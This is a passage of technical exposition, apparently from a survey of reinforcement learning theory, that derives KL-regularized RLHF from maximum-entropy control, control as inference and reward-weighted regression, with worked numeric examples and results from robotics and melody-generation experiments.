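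*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) derived these equations with β = 1 for systems with random transitions. The 2008 method had handled such systems with an approximation that assumed randomness has little effect on behaviour. The 2010 derivation maximizes the entropy of each action given only what the agent has seen so far. This prevents future states from influencing earlier actions, since a driver, for example, cannot choose a road because of a traffic jam that has not yet formed. The resulting model also has the smallest worst-case prediction loss among models that match the observed features. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) extended the approach to games and other settings where information arrives over time.

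The 2010 paper tests its method by learning a cost function from five imperfect demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. A controller optimized for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better. A rival method performed badly because no cost function made the imperfect flights optimal. Human preference data are also imperfect, but a model can still learn from them if it gives good choices a higher probability without requiring perfect ones.

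Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, used the equations to train agents on a known reward. Their objective adds an entropy bonus to every step:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \beta H\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\right)\right].$$

Soft Q-learning trains a neural network to predict Q by moving each prediction towards the observed reward plus the soft value of the next state. For robots with continuous movements, the sum over actions becomes an integral, and drawing an action from the optimal policy is difficult, so soft Q-learning trains a second network to draw approximate samples. A language model does not have this difficulty at a single step, because it chooses from a finite vocabulary.

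Researchers in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning wanted random behaviour for practical reasons. Levine (2018), in the standard tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes one of their examples, a four-legged robot rewarded for speed in any direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the robot to run in one arbitrary direction, whereas the optimal maximum-entropy policy chooses all directions with equal probability. That policy is a good starting point for later training on a particular direction. Language-model developers instead get a broad starting policy by training a model to predict text, then narrow it with reward training.

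The bonus also counts entropy that the agent will collect later. Levine distinguishes this from a common heuristic that makes the policy more random in the states it visits, without steering it towards states where it will have many good options. The full objective is simpler to implement, since it only requires subtracting β times the log-probability of each chosen action from the reward. Ziegler and colleagues made the corresponding change for RLHF by subtracting β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities.

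### Entropy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference

An entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses uniformly at random. If there are n actions and u gives each a probability of 1/n, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{1/n} = \log n - H(\pi).$$

Adding βH(π) to the reward is therefore the same as subtracting β KL(π‖u), apart from the constant β log n. With a general reference policy, the soft value becomes

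$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

and V/β is the logarithm of Todorov's desirability function.

Changing the reference greatly changes the optimum. In the three-response example, the optimum for a uniform reference at β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. With the original reference model, which assigns C a low probability, the optimum gives C a probability of only 0.421.

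A uniform reference would be useless for real text. Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks allowed roughly 10^113 continuations, nearly all of them gibberish. Suppose one continuation were good and all the others had zero reward. With a uniform reference, the good one would need a reward of about 260β to reach a probability of one half. With a pretrained reference model that gave it a probability of one in a thousand, it would need about 7β. In RLHF, most of the information about what counts as plausible text comes from the reference model.

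The constant log n also matters when the number of choices varies. On the map, a KL penalty towards random turns would leave the routes at one half, one quarter and one quarter, as random turning does. The entropy bonus gives one third each because the extra choice on the shared road adds entropy. In text of variable length, every additional token can add to the bonus. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a uniform choice adds about 10.8β per token, so without a length penalty the partition function over all strings would be infinite. A reference model that assigns a sensible probability to stopping avoids this.

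Levine points out that a uniform prior over actions loses no generality, because the reward can absorb any other prior. With the modified reward $r + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the maximum-entropy objective is exactly the KL-regularized objective. The step from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning to RLHF is therefore mathematically small, and the new element is a reference policy that can already do most of the task.

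### Treating success as evidence

Control as inference treats choosing actions as inferring what an agent probably did, given that its behaviour was optimal. Levine traces the connection between control and inference to Rudolf Kalman's 1960 work on systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In 2006, *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, by Toussaint and Storkey, presented an algorithm that computes optimal policies by expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between inferring unobserved quantities and refitting the model. Later that year, a report by Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDP's*, based the approach on an equivalence between maximizing expected reward and maximizing a likelihood.

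In Levine's version, each step has an optimality variable, O, an imaginary yes-or-no event whose probability is the exponential of the reward. The exponential is a modelling choice. Because probabilities cannot exceed one, rewards must not be positive. Subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward ensures this without changing the result.

For a language model, one optimality variable at the end of the response is enough. Let the reference model be the prior, and let

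$$p(O=1\mid y) = e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this likelihood and renormalizes, so the posterior over responses is the tilted distribution. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues later interpreted RLHF this way.

In the three-response example with β = 1, the likelihoods of A, B and C are 0.050, 0.135 and 1. If we draw responses from the reference model and keep each with a probability equal to its likelihood, we keep about 12 percent of them, and those follow the posterior, which is the tilted distribution. The optimality variable is a device for turning rewards into weights, and using it doesn't require believing that responses really succeed or fail in this way.

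Exact inference is usually too expensive, so statisticians choose an approximate distribution π and improve it by raising a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. The evidence here is O = 1. Multiplying and dividing by π, and using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), gives

$$\log p(O=1) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(O=1\mid y)}{\pi(y)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log p(O=1\mid y) - \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

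Substituting the likelihood turns the right-hand side into

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r_{\max}\right) = \frac{J(\pi)-r_{\max}}{\beta}.$$

The bound, known as the evidence lower bound, is therefore the KL-regularized objective rescaled and shifted, so maximizing one maximizes the other. The gap between the log-probability of the evidence and the bound is KL(π‖π*), the divergence of π from the posterior π*. In the example, the log-probability of the evidence is −2.13. Using the reference model as the approximation gives a bound of −2.60, which leaves a gap of 0.47. Using the tilted distribution instead closes the gap.

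Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, classify algorithms by how they approximate the posterior. An iterative method solves for it separately in each situation. An amortised method trains a function, such as a neural network, that produces an approximate posterior for any situation. RLHF is amortised because one set of trained weights serves every prompt. Like Levine, Millidge and colleagues assume a uniform prior over actions, and they suggest that algorithms could also be classified by whether the prior is uniform or learned. RLHF's prior is a learned language model.

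### Optimism about luck

Inference gives the right answer when actions fully determine outcomes. When outcomes are random, naive inference makes the same error as the linear Bellman equation did with the coin toss, because the agent's success is evidence about its luck as well as its choices.

Consider a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 0.5, so a sure payment of 1 is better. Naive inference at β = 1 values the gamble at

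$$\log\mathbb{E}[e^r] = \log\left(0.1\,e^5 + 0.9\,e^0\right) = 2.76,$$

well above the sure payment. The rare win dominates the average of exponentials. Under the posterior, the chance of winning is 94 percent, because winning is by far the likeliest explanation of success. If the two options have equal prior probability, naive inference chooses the gamble 85 percent of the time.

Lowering the temperature makes this worse. At β = 0.5 the inferred value of the gamble rises to 3.85, and it tends to 5, the best possible outcome, as β approaches zero. With deterministic dynamics, the same limit recovers ordinary reward maximization.

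Levine traces the error to conditioning on optimality, which changes the probabilities of the next states as well as the actions. The value of an action becomes the reward plus $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{V(s')}]$, whereas the soft Bellman equation uses the average of $V(s')$. The two expressions agree when only one next state is possible. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2013), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference (Extended Abstract)*, likewise found that using Bayesian inference directly leads to risk-sensitive control.

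Levine corrects this by approximating the posterior with a restricted family of distributions, in which the transition probabilities are fixed at their real values and only the policy varies. The transition terms then cancel from the evidence bound, which leaves expected reward plus entropy. Maximizing this sum gives the same soft Bellman equations as the 2010 derivation from causal entropy. The gamble is now worth 0.5, and the agent chooses it 38 percent of the time instead of 85 percent. The agent still takes this worse option fairly often because the entropy bonus rewards a more random policy.

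The restriction prevents the bound from reaching the log-evidence. For the gamble alone, the log-evidence is 2.76 and the best bound is 0.5. The difference, 2.26, is the KL divergence between the gamble's real odds and the odds inferred from success.

The resulting policy also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Bhole and colleagues credit Rawlik and co-workers with showing that minimizing the reverse KL, with the real dynamics held fixed, gives entropy-regularized control. Later work showed that minimizing the forward KL gives the same policy as conditioning on success. In the gamble, the forward KL reproduces the 85 percent and the reverse KL gives the 38 percent. RLHF's objective uses the reverse KL. It averages the rewards of real outcomes and penalizes only the model's own token choices, so it avoids this optimism even if a user or an external tool responds unpredictably.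 A method that averaged exp(reward/β) over whole sampled conversations would reintroduce the optimism.

Toussaint and Storkey's framework avoids the problem differently, and Levine notes that it yields policies that maximize expected reward. The exponential matters because if the probability of success were instead the reward divided by 5, the gamble would succeed with probability 0.1 and the sure payment with probability 0.2, so maximizing the likelihood would correctly choose the sure payment.

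*On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2012) showed how to remove the remaining randomness by solving a sequence of KL-regularized problems. Each solution becomes the reference for the next problem, and the sequence converges to the ordinary optimal policy. In the gamble example, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the gamble by $e^{-0.5}$, so after ten rounds its probability is below one percent. A fixed reference model prevents this convergence. If a developer retrained against the same reward with the latest model as the reference, two exact rounds at β = 1 would have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.5.

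### Uncertainty about the environment

Levine's correction stops the agent from being optimistic about random outcomes, but it still assumes that the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that in reinforcement learning the agent must act before it knows them. It must sometimes try an action to find out how good it is. The "posterior" of control as inference does not represent the probability that an action is best given the agent's data, so it gives no guidance on which actions are worth trying.

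The example has N actions, and only the reward of action 2 is unknown. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 always gives either 2 or −2, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. Every other action gives slightly less than 1. If there are many rounds ahead, the best plan is to try action 2 once, which loses at most 3 in reward compared with action 1, and then keep taking the better of the two. The average regret of this plan, meaning the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew action 2's reward from the start, is 1.5.

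Soft Q-learning uses only the expected reward of action 2, which is zero, so it gives action 2 less probability than each of the other N − 1 actions, whose expected rewards are about 1. With 100 actions, it would try action 2 about once in 270 rounds at a temperature of 1, and about once in 730 at a temperature of 0.5. Even at the best temperature, at which the agent chooses almost uniformly at random, regret grows in proportion to N.

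Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, does much better. In each round, the agent draws one possible world according to its current beliefs and acts as if that world were real. Here it tries action 2 with probability one half in every round until it learns which world is real. Its average regret is 2, however many other actions there are.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also derive K-learning, a modified form of control as inference that accounts for the agent's uncertainty. In this example, K-learning values action 2 by averaging the exponential of its reward over the possible worlds and taking the logarithm. At a temperature of 1, that gives $\log(0.5e^2 + 0.5e^{-2})$, or about 1.33, so K-learning values the unknown action above the certain reward of 1. With a temperature tuned to the problem, its average regret is at most 2.2. In larger problems, K-learning adds a bonus to each action that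 shrinks as the agent tries it more often.

This is the same formula that overvalued the gamble, but here its optimism is useful. Losing the gamble teaches the agent nothing, since the odds are already known and the next draw is independent. Trying action 2 once reveals its value, which the agent can use in every later round. Whether the optimism is useful depends on whether the formula averages over chance or over uncertainty that experience can remove.

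A harder test, DeepSea, requires a long sequence of correct choices. The agent descends an N-by-N grid, moving left or right at each step. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right every time. Random moves succeed with probability $2^{-N}$, or about one in a million for N = 20. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well on large grids, while soft Q-learning did not. This was true with both lookup tables and small neural networks. Because these problems were built to require exploration, the results show that soft Q-learning has this weakness but not how often it matters.

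### What defenders can reply

O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that algorithms from this framework are easy to implement with neural networks and can perform extremely well when exploration is not the bottleneck. They also accept the inference view as a way to understand the algorithms, as long as nobody mistakes its probabilities for beliefs about which action is best.

A defender can go further and say that the derivation addresses planning problems, in which the rewards and dynamics are given. The evidence bound and the soft Bellman equations remain correct for those problems. But this reply does not defend every claim made for the derivation. Levine's tutorial lists a natural exploration strategy among the framework's advantages, and that strategy fails on the one-unknown-action problem.

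The ideal alternative, a fully Bayesian agent, is intractable because it would have to consider every future observation and how it would respond, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the horizon. Thompson sampling and K-learning are also approximations. K-learning stays close to the original framework, and its success suggests that the framework omitted a quantity it could have included, though O'Donoghue and colleagues left open how to extend K-learning to large problems.

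For language models, the strength of the objection depends on where the reward comes from. The transitions are known, so in the standard RLHF pipeline the uncertainty is in the reward model. Sampling an unusual response produces another score from that model but no new human judgment. A bonus for uncertainty would therefore push training towards responses on which the reward model is least reliable, and nothing would correct its errors. Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty partly to keep the language model away from such responses. The case for exploration is stronger if people label new responses during training, or if a program can check the answers.

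A good reference model can make exploration much easier, but O'Donoghue and colleagues' experiments did not test this. In a 20-step DeepSea problem, a starting policy that moves right 90 percent of the time finds the prize in about 12 percent of attempts, compared with one in a million for a policy that moves uniformly at random. A policy that moves right only 10 percent of the time would succeed once in 10^20 attempts, and a KL penalty towards it would make the correct sequence even harder to learn.

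## Derivations from reward-weighted regression and related policy search

Reward-weighted regression turns learning from reward into ordinary supervised learning, without the action values that soft Q-learning uses. Language-model developers follow nearly the same procedure when they fine-tune on filtered samples.

### Sample, weight and refit

In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied a learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989. The rule can change a policy's parameters by large amounts in one step, which is normally risky. They showed that the rule is a form of expectation-maximization and used this to prove that, under certain conditions, each step still raises the average reward.

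Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, generalized the idea to control robot arms. Given sampled actions $a_i$ in states $s_i$ with rewards $r_i$, and an increasing positive function w, each round has two steps:

$$q_i = \frac{w(r_i)}{\sum_j w(r_j)}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i q_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

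The E-step on the left computes each sample's share of the total weight. The M-step on the right fits the policy by maximum likelihood, weighting each sample by its share. If the policy adds Gaussian noise to a linear function of the state, the M-step is a weighted linear regression.

Their weight for an action with cost c was proportional to $e^{-\tau c}$, so τ corresponds to 1/β. The algorithm reset τ every round to the inverse of the weighted average cost, which made the weights more selective as the robot improved. In a one-dimensional test, this adjustment made convergence four times as fast. After about two hours of real-time training, a simulated three-joint arm had learned to trace a figure eight with motor commands almost identical to the optimal ones. A seven-joint arm needed about six hours and traced the figure almost as well, though its commands were further from the optimum.

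### What the refit converges to

Suppose the samples come from the reference model and the weights are exp(reward/β). With many samples, the M-step maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = Z\sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\pi_\theta(y),$$

because $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ equals $Z\pi^*(y)$, where $\pi^*$ is the tilted distribution. The forward KL between the two distributions is

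$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\pi^*(y) - \sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

Training cannot affect the first sum, so the refit minimizes the forward KL. RLHF minimizes the reverse KL to the same target. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves this and compares RLHF with distribution-matching methods that minimize the forward KL.

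A model that can represent the tilted distribution has the same optimum under both objectives, but a more limited model may not. Suppose a network has to give responses A and C equal probability. At β = 0.5, the target probabilities of A, B and C are 0.031, 0.081 and 0.888. Minimizing the forward KL gives A and C the average of their target probabilities, so the result is 0.46, 0.08 and 0.46. Minimizing the reverse KL gives 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, because the reverse KL penalizes the model more heavily for producing A, which is rare under the target. Reward-weighted regression and RLHF can therefore produce different policies from the same network and target.

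The refit also depends on which responses are in the batch. If 20 samples from the reference model contain 14 copies of A, five of B and one of C, an exact refit at β = 1 gives the tilted distribution, and the one copy of C supplies 42 percent of the total weight. If the batch instead contains 14 copies of A and six of B, the refit gives A a probability of 0.46, B 0.54 and C zero. A neural network generalizes between similar responses, so it would probably still give C some probability, but the batch contains no information about C's reward.

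### Limits on a single update

A small batch can also mislead a robot about which situations to avoid. If it has tried only bad actions in some state, a policy chosen purely for its return will avoid that state, even if a good action exists there. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) addressed this problem in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* by limiting how far the new policy may depart from the data. Their method, REPS, maximizes expected reward subject to

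$$\mathrm{KL}(p^\pi\,\|\,q) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $p^\pi$ is the distribution of state-action pairs under the new policy and q is their distribution in the observed data. The solution multiplies the data distribution by exp(δ/η) and normalizes over the actions in each state. Here δ is the Bellman error, the reward plus the expected value of the next state minus the value of the current one. A positive δ means that the action did better than the state's value predicted.

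The weight η plays the same role as β, but the algorithm calculates η from the limit ε. In the three-response example, a limit of 0.680 gives η = 1 and a limit of 2.37 gives η = 0.5. Doubling every reward would double η and leave the new policy unchanged, whereas doubling them with a fixed β would have the same effect as halving β.

Methods that learn by reweighting their own samples, such as REPS, need a starting policy that already produces some good ones. Peters and his co-authors tested REPS on a simulated table-tennis robot that had to choose among prepared strokes. Training that started from a policy that hit 24 percent of balls successfully could stall at about 39 percent. With a better starting policy, it reached up to 59 percent.

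Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, combined this approach with deep neural networks. Their method, MPO, starts from the evidence bound from control as inference and improves it in two stages. The E-step weights each action by exp(Q/η), where Q is the expected return of taking that action and then following the current policy. A hard limit on the reverse KL from the current policy determines η. They used a limit rather than a penalty because rewards and KL divergences have no common scale, which makes a penalty's weight hard to choose.

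MPO's M-step fits a network to the weighted actions. A second limit, on the forward KL from the current policy, is meant to reduce overfitting to the samples. The learned Q-function lets the algorithm compare several actions in a recorded state without trying them in the environment.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used a simpler procedure in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (AWR). AWR weights an action by exp(A/β), where the advantage A is the return that followed the action minus the average return from that state. The derivation limits the average reverse KL from the sampling policy, which is a mixture of the recent policies whose data are in a replay buffer of the latest 50,000 samples. The resulting optimum is the sampling policy times exp(A/β), divided by a partition function. In practice, Peng and colleagues fixed β and capped very large weights. Rafailov and colleagues cited four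 works for the tilted optimum, including AWR and the 2007 reward-weighted regression paper.

| Method | Weight on a sample | Limit on the update | Distribution from which it measures KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | Increasing function of reward, often exponential | No explicit KL limit | None; samples come from the current policy |
| REPS | exp(Bellman error/η) | Reverse KL at most ε | Observed data, which come from the last policy in repeated training |
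| MPO | exp(Q/η) | Reverse KL in the E-step, forward KL in the M-step | Current policy |
| AWR | exp(advantage/β) | Reverse KL at most ε in the derivation, fixed β in practice | Mixture of recent policies |

AWR finished with a higher average return than reward-weighted regression and PPO on each of six standard simulated control tasks. On the task with a four-legged robot, AWR's average return over five training runs was 5,067, compared with 181 for reward-weighted regression and 1,161 for PPO. Soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy method, did better on that task, with 5,909.

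Removing either the replay buffer or the baseline (the average return that AWR subtracts) made AWR noticeably worse. Without the baseline, states with high returns receive more total weight, because the regression leaves out the division by the partition function. Adding a constant to all the rewards in a state therefore changes that state's weight, even though the optimal policy stays the same. For example, if every response to one prompt earns 3 points more than the responses to another, the first prompt's samples count about 20 times as much at β = 1, although the extra points don't affect which response is better. Subtracting each prompt's average reward corrects this.

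### Limiting a step and anchoring a policy

A KL term can limit how far each update moves from the previous policy, or it can keep the policy near a fixed reference throughout training. The formula for one exact step is the same in both cases, so they differ only from the second step onward.

If the reference moves, as in Rawlik and colleagues' sequence of problems, the exponential weights accumulate. Two steps give

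$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\,e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta},$$

and k steps give $\pi_k \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, the tilted distribution for a temperature of β/k. With β = 1, the three-response example develops as follows.

| Steps | A | B | C | Reverse KL from previous policy | Reverse KL from original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
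| 0 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.888 | 0.490 | 2.367 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.986 | 0.075 | 2.893 |

Each step moves the policy less than the one before, but the KL from the original reference keeps rising towards 2.996, its value for a policy that always produces C. A developer monitoring only the KL between successive policies would think training had become very conservative.

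The anchor's influence can fade even faster with a constant ε than with a constant β. If ε is 0.680 for both steps, the second step raises C to about 0.96, because the algorithm lowers η until the step reaches that limit.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that repeated reward-weighted regression converges to a policy with the highest possible return when no neural network or other approximation limits the policy. Their weights are the returns, shifted to be positive, so the result does not depend on exponential weighting. The starting policy's preferences disappear in the limit, except perhaps among equally good actions.

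They avoided the exponential because an increasing transformation of rewards can change which policy is best, contrary to what Peters and Schaal had claimed. For example, given a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1, repeated refitting with exponential weights would converge to the gamble, although the sure payment is better on average. MPO avoids this problem by averaging returns to get Q before taking the exponential.

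An objective can include both kinds of KL term:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Its exact optimum is

$$\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_k^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\;e^{r/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

The fixed point, where $\pi_{k+1}=\pi_k$, is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ for any α. The limit on each step therefore changes how fast training converges, while the fixed reference determines the policy it converges to. With α = β = 1, C's probability rises to 0.168, 0.278 and 0.347 in the first three steps and converges to 0.421. The RLHF pipeline that Ziegler and colleagues used has both a step limit and a fixed reference, because PPO limits each update and the KL penalty is measured against the original model.

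Reward-weighted regression can also stay anchored to a fixed reference policy if it weights each sample $y$ from the current policy $\pi_k$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/\pi_k(y)$. Dividing by $\pi_k(y)$ lowers the weight of responses that training has already made more common. Once the policy equals the tilted distribution, every response has the same weight, $Z$, and further refitting leaves the policy unchanged.

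*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that KL control holds the prior fixed and performs only an E-step, whereas expectation-maximization methods also update the prior. Like KL control, RLHF holds the prior fixed and performs only the E-step, even though its formula for one step also appears in AWR.

AWR can come close to either arrangement, depending on its data. With a larger replay buffer, old samples stay longer, so the sampling mixture and the policy change more slowly. Peng and colleagues also trained AWR on fixed datasets of one million time steps, where the sampling policy never changes and so acts as a permanent reference. AWR matched or outperformed the policies that produced the data.

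### Filtered samples in language-model training

Developers often replace the exponential weights with a simple filter. They sample responses, keep those that score well under a reward model or pass an automated check, and fine-tune on them as if people had written them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this as reward-weighted fine-tuning in which failed responses have zero weight, and cites as examples the language-model methods STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, from 2022 and 2023. Both kinds of weight also appear in control, where Millidge and colleagues show that the cross-entropy method, which uses a threshold, shares an update rule with model-predictive path-integral control, a planning algorithm that uses an exponential.

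A filter that keeps B and C turns the reference probabilities into 0.833 for B and 0.167 for C, so B remains five times as likely even though C has the higher reward. Repeating the same filter changes nothing, because every response from the new policy already passes. Later rounds can still help in practice if the first fit was incomplete or if the first batch contained no correct answer to some prompts.

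Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For n = 4, the kept response is A with probability 0.240, B with 0.574 and C with 0.185. No response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference, so the reverse KL from the reference is at most log n. This limit grows if developers fine-tune on the kept responses and repeat the procedure. Two exact rounds of best-of-four give the same distribution as one round of best-of-16, and C's probability rises to 0.560.

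Filtered fine-tuning usually has no explicit KL penalty. *Agent Q*, a 2024 paper on web agents, notes that its filtered baselines restrain the model only implicitly, through the limited number of training rounds. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, restarts each round of fine-tuning from the same base checkpoint to avoid drift, and adds the new successful trajectories to the old ones. Restarting brings the weights back near the base model, but it does not correct for samples from later policies, so the target can still move.

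Recent work has made the connection with reinforcement learning explicit. Qin and Springenberg (2025) call their paper *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, and Springenberg was also one of MPO's authors. For non-negative rewards, the argument uses the inequality $u \ge 1+\log u$, with u as the ratio of the new policy to the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,r\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right].$$

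Reward-weighted fine-tuning maximizes the right-hand side, so it raises a lower bound on expected reward. The bound is exact at the reference and becomes loose as the policy moves away. If only C counts as a success and training raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.50, the expected reward is 0.50 but the bound is only 0.165. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Qin and Springenberg's method as tightening the bound by multiplying each example's weight by the ratio of the new policy to the reference, with a cap on the ratio.

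Such reweighting can make drift worse. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward-weighted regression framework to analyse dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each example by the model's current probability for it. Likely examples get more weight and become likelier still, so training concentrates on fewer and fewer of them. To counter this, the paper adds a small forward-KL penalty for departing from the fixed base model. After training on 10,000 medical questions, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 42.0 percent on medical tests with the penalty and 29.2 percent without it, compared with 31.4 percent for the base model. The penalty mattered much less on mathematics, where the version without it did slightly better with 30,000 training examples.

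It is still unclear how much filtered fine-tuning loses by ignoring failed attempts. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that training only on successful samples was competitive with PPO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They attributed most of GRPO's advantage to discarding prompts on which every response fails.

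Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a larger gap when training a four-billion-parameter model on counting problems, using the same 73 prompts and answer checker for both methods. GRPO reached 77.8 percent on new problems, while fine-tuning on correct samples from the base model reached 66.9 percent, no better than the base model's 67.3. Fine-tuning for three rounds in total, with new correct samples from the updated model after each round, raised accuracy to 70.1 percent and closed about 30 percent of the gap. GRPO's advantage did not come from a KL penalty, because these runs had none.

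The filtered data also had the imbalance that a baseline corrects in AWR. Of the 7,961 correct samples from Chaudhry's 100-prompt mixed set, only 595 came from the 34 hard prompts. GRPO instead compares responses within each prompt. Most of its improvement came on hard problems, but it did not enlarge the set of problems that the model could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98 percent and the GRPO models about 96 percent.

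## Documents linking control theory to RLHF and DPO

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017), a paper on generating melodies, connects control theory to RLHF. Jaques and colleagues started with a neural network trained to write tunes by predicting the next note. Its tunes wandered, and it often got stuck on one note. Reinforcement learning with rewards from music theory could correct these faults, but it could also overwrite what the network had learned from real songs. They therefore penalized the retrained network for departing from the original. They called this KL control, described it as a branch of stochastic optimal control, and cited Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik when setting up the method.

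### A pretrained network as the prior policy

Their objective, for a distribution q over whole sequences, is

$$L(q) = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[r] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where p is the pretrained network's distribution. Multiplying by c gives the KL-regularized objective with β = c.

Jaques and colleagues adapted two existing methods and changed the prior policy in both. Rawlik's Ψ-learning penalized KL divergence from the previous policy, which limited each update. G-learning, a 2015 method by Fox, Pakman and Tishby, penalized divergence from a uniform policy. Jaques and colleagues instead used a frozen copy of the pretrained network, later called the reference model in RLHF.

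They compared three algorithms. The simplest adds each note's log-probability under the frozen network to the note's reward, then runs ordinary Q-learning. Because Q-learning values a note by its best continuation and this version has no entropy bonus, its optimal policy always produces the same sequence. To get variety, they sampled notes with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the learned values.

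The token tree from the control derivation illustrates this error. At β = 1, the best continuation after token a is response A, so token a has a value of log 0.70, while token b has a value of 3 + log 0.05. Sampling tokens in proportion to their exponentiated values gives b a probability of 0.589, but the exact optimum is 0.421. The calculation gives token a too little probability because it ignores response B, which is almost as good a continuation as A.

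Generalized Ψ-learning uses the soft Bellman equations instead:

$$\Psi(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a\mid s) + \log\sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s',a')}.$$

The policy is proportional to $e^{\Psi}$, which gives token b the correct probability of 0.421. G-learning trains a network to predict $G = \Psi - \log p$ and multiplies $e^G$ by the frozen network's probabilities when it generates a sequence. For token b, Ψ is 0.004 and G is 3. With exact learning, both methods produce the same policy, so any difference between them in practice comes from imperfect training.

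In the melody experiment, Jaques and colleagues also discounted future rewards by half at every note, so the tilted distribution over whole sequences was no longer the exact optimum. Ziegler and colleagues later trained without discounting, which made that distribution the exact optimum again.

### Melodies and molecules

The pretrained network had learned from 30,000 songs. The reward was based on a composition textbook and subtracted 100 each time the network repeated a note excessively. Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies from each model.

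| Measure | Pretrained network | Q-learning with log prior | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes belonging to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
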